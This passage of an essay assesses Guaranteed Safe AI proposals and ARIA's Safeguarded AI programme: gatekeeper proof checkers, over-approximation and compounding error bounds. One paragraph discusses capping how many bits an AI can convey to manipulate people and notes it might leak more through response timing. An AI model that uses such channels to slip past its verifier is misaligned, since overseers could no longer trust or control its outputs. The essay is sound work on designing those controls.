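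Every guarantee about a physical system depends on assumptions, such as that a fan is working, and a monitor can check whether they still hold while the system is in use. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a real guarantee, contrary to the same author's claim that it would be pointless.

Ammann's boldest example is on Dickson's own topic. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes showing that a virus can't infect people by comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus enter a cell, the virus is harmless in this respect. The check doesn't require simulating 36 trillion cells, but because it is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

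Over-approximating pair by pair is a good way to shrink a problem, but the list of pairs has to be complete. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, which is a sugar, so a check that modelled only proteins could miss this attachment and classify influenza as harmless. The over-approximation would then be unsound, however accurately it treated each pair on the list.

Omohundro describes a simpler check in another comment on Ammann's essay. A safety board approves a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine makes only the sequences on that list. Comparing two sequences is an exact digital operation, so no error accumulates. The machine's proof doesn't cover whether the approved sequences are harmless, so the board is responsible for judging that.

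Human behaviour is harder to bound. When a critic asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, another commenter suggested assuming that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits of information. Ammann's essay describes a way to limit those bits. If a verifier accepts an AI's answer only when it is provably the one correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. The bits add up across answers without being amplified. At one answer a minute, they total at most 525,600 in a year, enough to store about 11,000 words of plain text. Nobody knows a safe value of N, and the AI might leak further bits through the time it takes to respond.

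### Promises that last a short time

Dickson's other complaint was that guarantees would cover only short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that this may be true but argues that short guarantees are still valuable, because a verifier can renew them and a backup controller can take over when renewal fails.

For a backup that can always recover, this works. Renewing a *probability* is less helpful. If each day's proof promises safety with probability 99.9%, then after a year of renewals the combined promise is

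0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 69%.

These chances of failure accumulate even if developers divide a long run into short ones. They still need a much smaller chance of failure each day, or a safe state that the system can reach whatever happens.

Some harm also continues after the AI stops running. A charger becomes harmless soon after it stops charging, but shutting down an AI doesn't remove a drug from patients who have taken it or recapture an organism that has escaped. For actions like these, the verifier has to bound the consequences for as long as they continue, even if the AI runs for only an hour.

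Ammann's essay recommends the method for domains that chaos doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Chaos still affects a grid, because wind and solar power depend on the weather, but operators keep reserves that can replace lost power within seconds or minutes. A domain should therefore be judged by whether the controller can correct for a disturbance before it affects the quantity in the specification.

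The essay also allows for human behaviour that averages out over many people. Suppose a million households each vary in their electricity use by about 1 kilowatt. If they vary independently, the total varies by about 1 megawatt. With a correlation of 0.01 between households, it varies by about 100 megawatts. Their use can be correlated because people watch the same football match and switch on their kettles at half-time. A grid operator can plan for a match, but a proof that assumed independence would underestimate the variation by a factor of a hundred.

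### How the British programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put these ideas into practice. In its first plan, from early 2024, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI models help people write a world model and then search for proofs, while a small verified program checks each proof. Only a system with a valid proof would go into use. The desired guarantee has the form

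for every plausible starting condition C, the probability of an unsafe run is at most p%.

This partly answers Dickson, since nobody has to know the real starting condition. But in a chaotic system, the worst starting condition determines p. In the doubling map without noise, even a very narrow interval contains a starting point that leads into the unsafe arc after 20 steps, so p would have to be 100%.

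Dalrymple hoped to show that the gatekeeper could be a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI, beginning with one narrow domain such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. Models from different fields would feed into one another, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a power-grid model. Each of these sideways links in the stack would need its own error bound and amplification factor.

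In a later edition, Dalrymple widened the machine-learning part of the programme to allow not only sound bounds but also estimates that are certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that, at any given moment, the calculation behind such an estimate may have missed an important group of possibilities. Nobody knows how far the estimate still is from the truth, so it provides no number to use in the chain formula.

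ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million, as part of a "strategic pivot", according to its *funded projects* page. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announced Ammann as the new director and said that the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

The £18 million went towards tools for modelling and proof instead. In *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for the change: AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected, and an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason concerns chaos or failed proofs, so the change should not be read as a concession to the critics.

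Still, the programme now starts with software, where errors accumulate least because refinement can be exact. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Even Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

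The plan still includes physical systems. Ammann describes controllers for energy or transport made up of a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a certificate for the combination. The reading list includes Capucci and Myers's algebra, which at least has the form of an error budget, because connected parts use up a limited amount of slack.

The aim is more modest for climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy, which Ammann writes may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". The document doesn't define consistency, but it presumably means that the parts of a model agree with one another and with their stated assumptions. Checking for this would catch the mismatch between the battery teams' proofs, where a cell had four neighbours in one and six in the other, but it would miss an error in three battery models that all use the same wrong heat capacity,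 because those models agree. A consistent climate model could help people reason about policy, but its consistency would not limit how far the real climate can differ from it.

### Questions for anyone who claims an end-to-end bound

1. Which physical quantity does the bound limit, and for how long? If the harm can outlast the AI's use, does the bound cover that time too?
2. How wide is the final bound compared with the safety margin?
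3. What is the lowest level in the stack, and how does anyone know how far it is from reality?
4. Which relation did the developers prove at each link? Does any link rest only on an average error in tests?
5. By how much can each level and each time step multiply an error, and for which states do those factors hold?
6. Where do the probabilities come from? Would they still be right if the AI, or a person, chose the disturbances?
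7. How likely is the model to be wrong in a single step, how many steps does the promise cover, and how many observations support the figure?
8. If an assumption fails during use, what will detect the failure, and can the system still reach a safe state by then?
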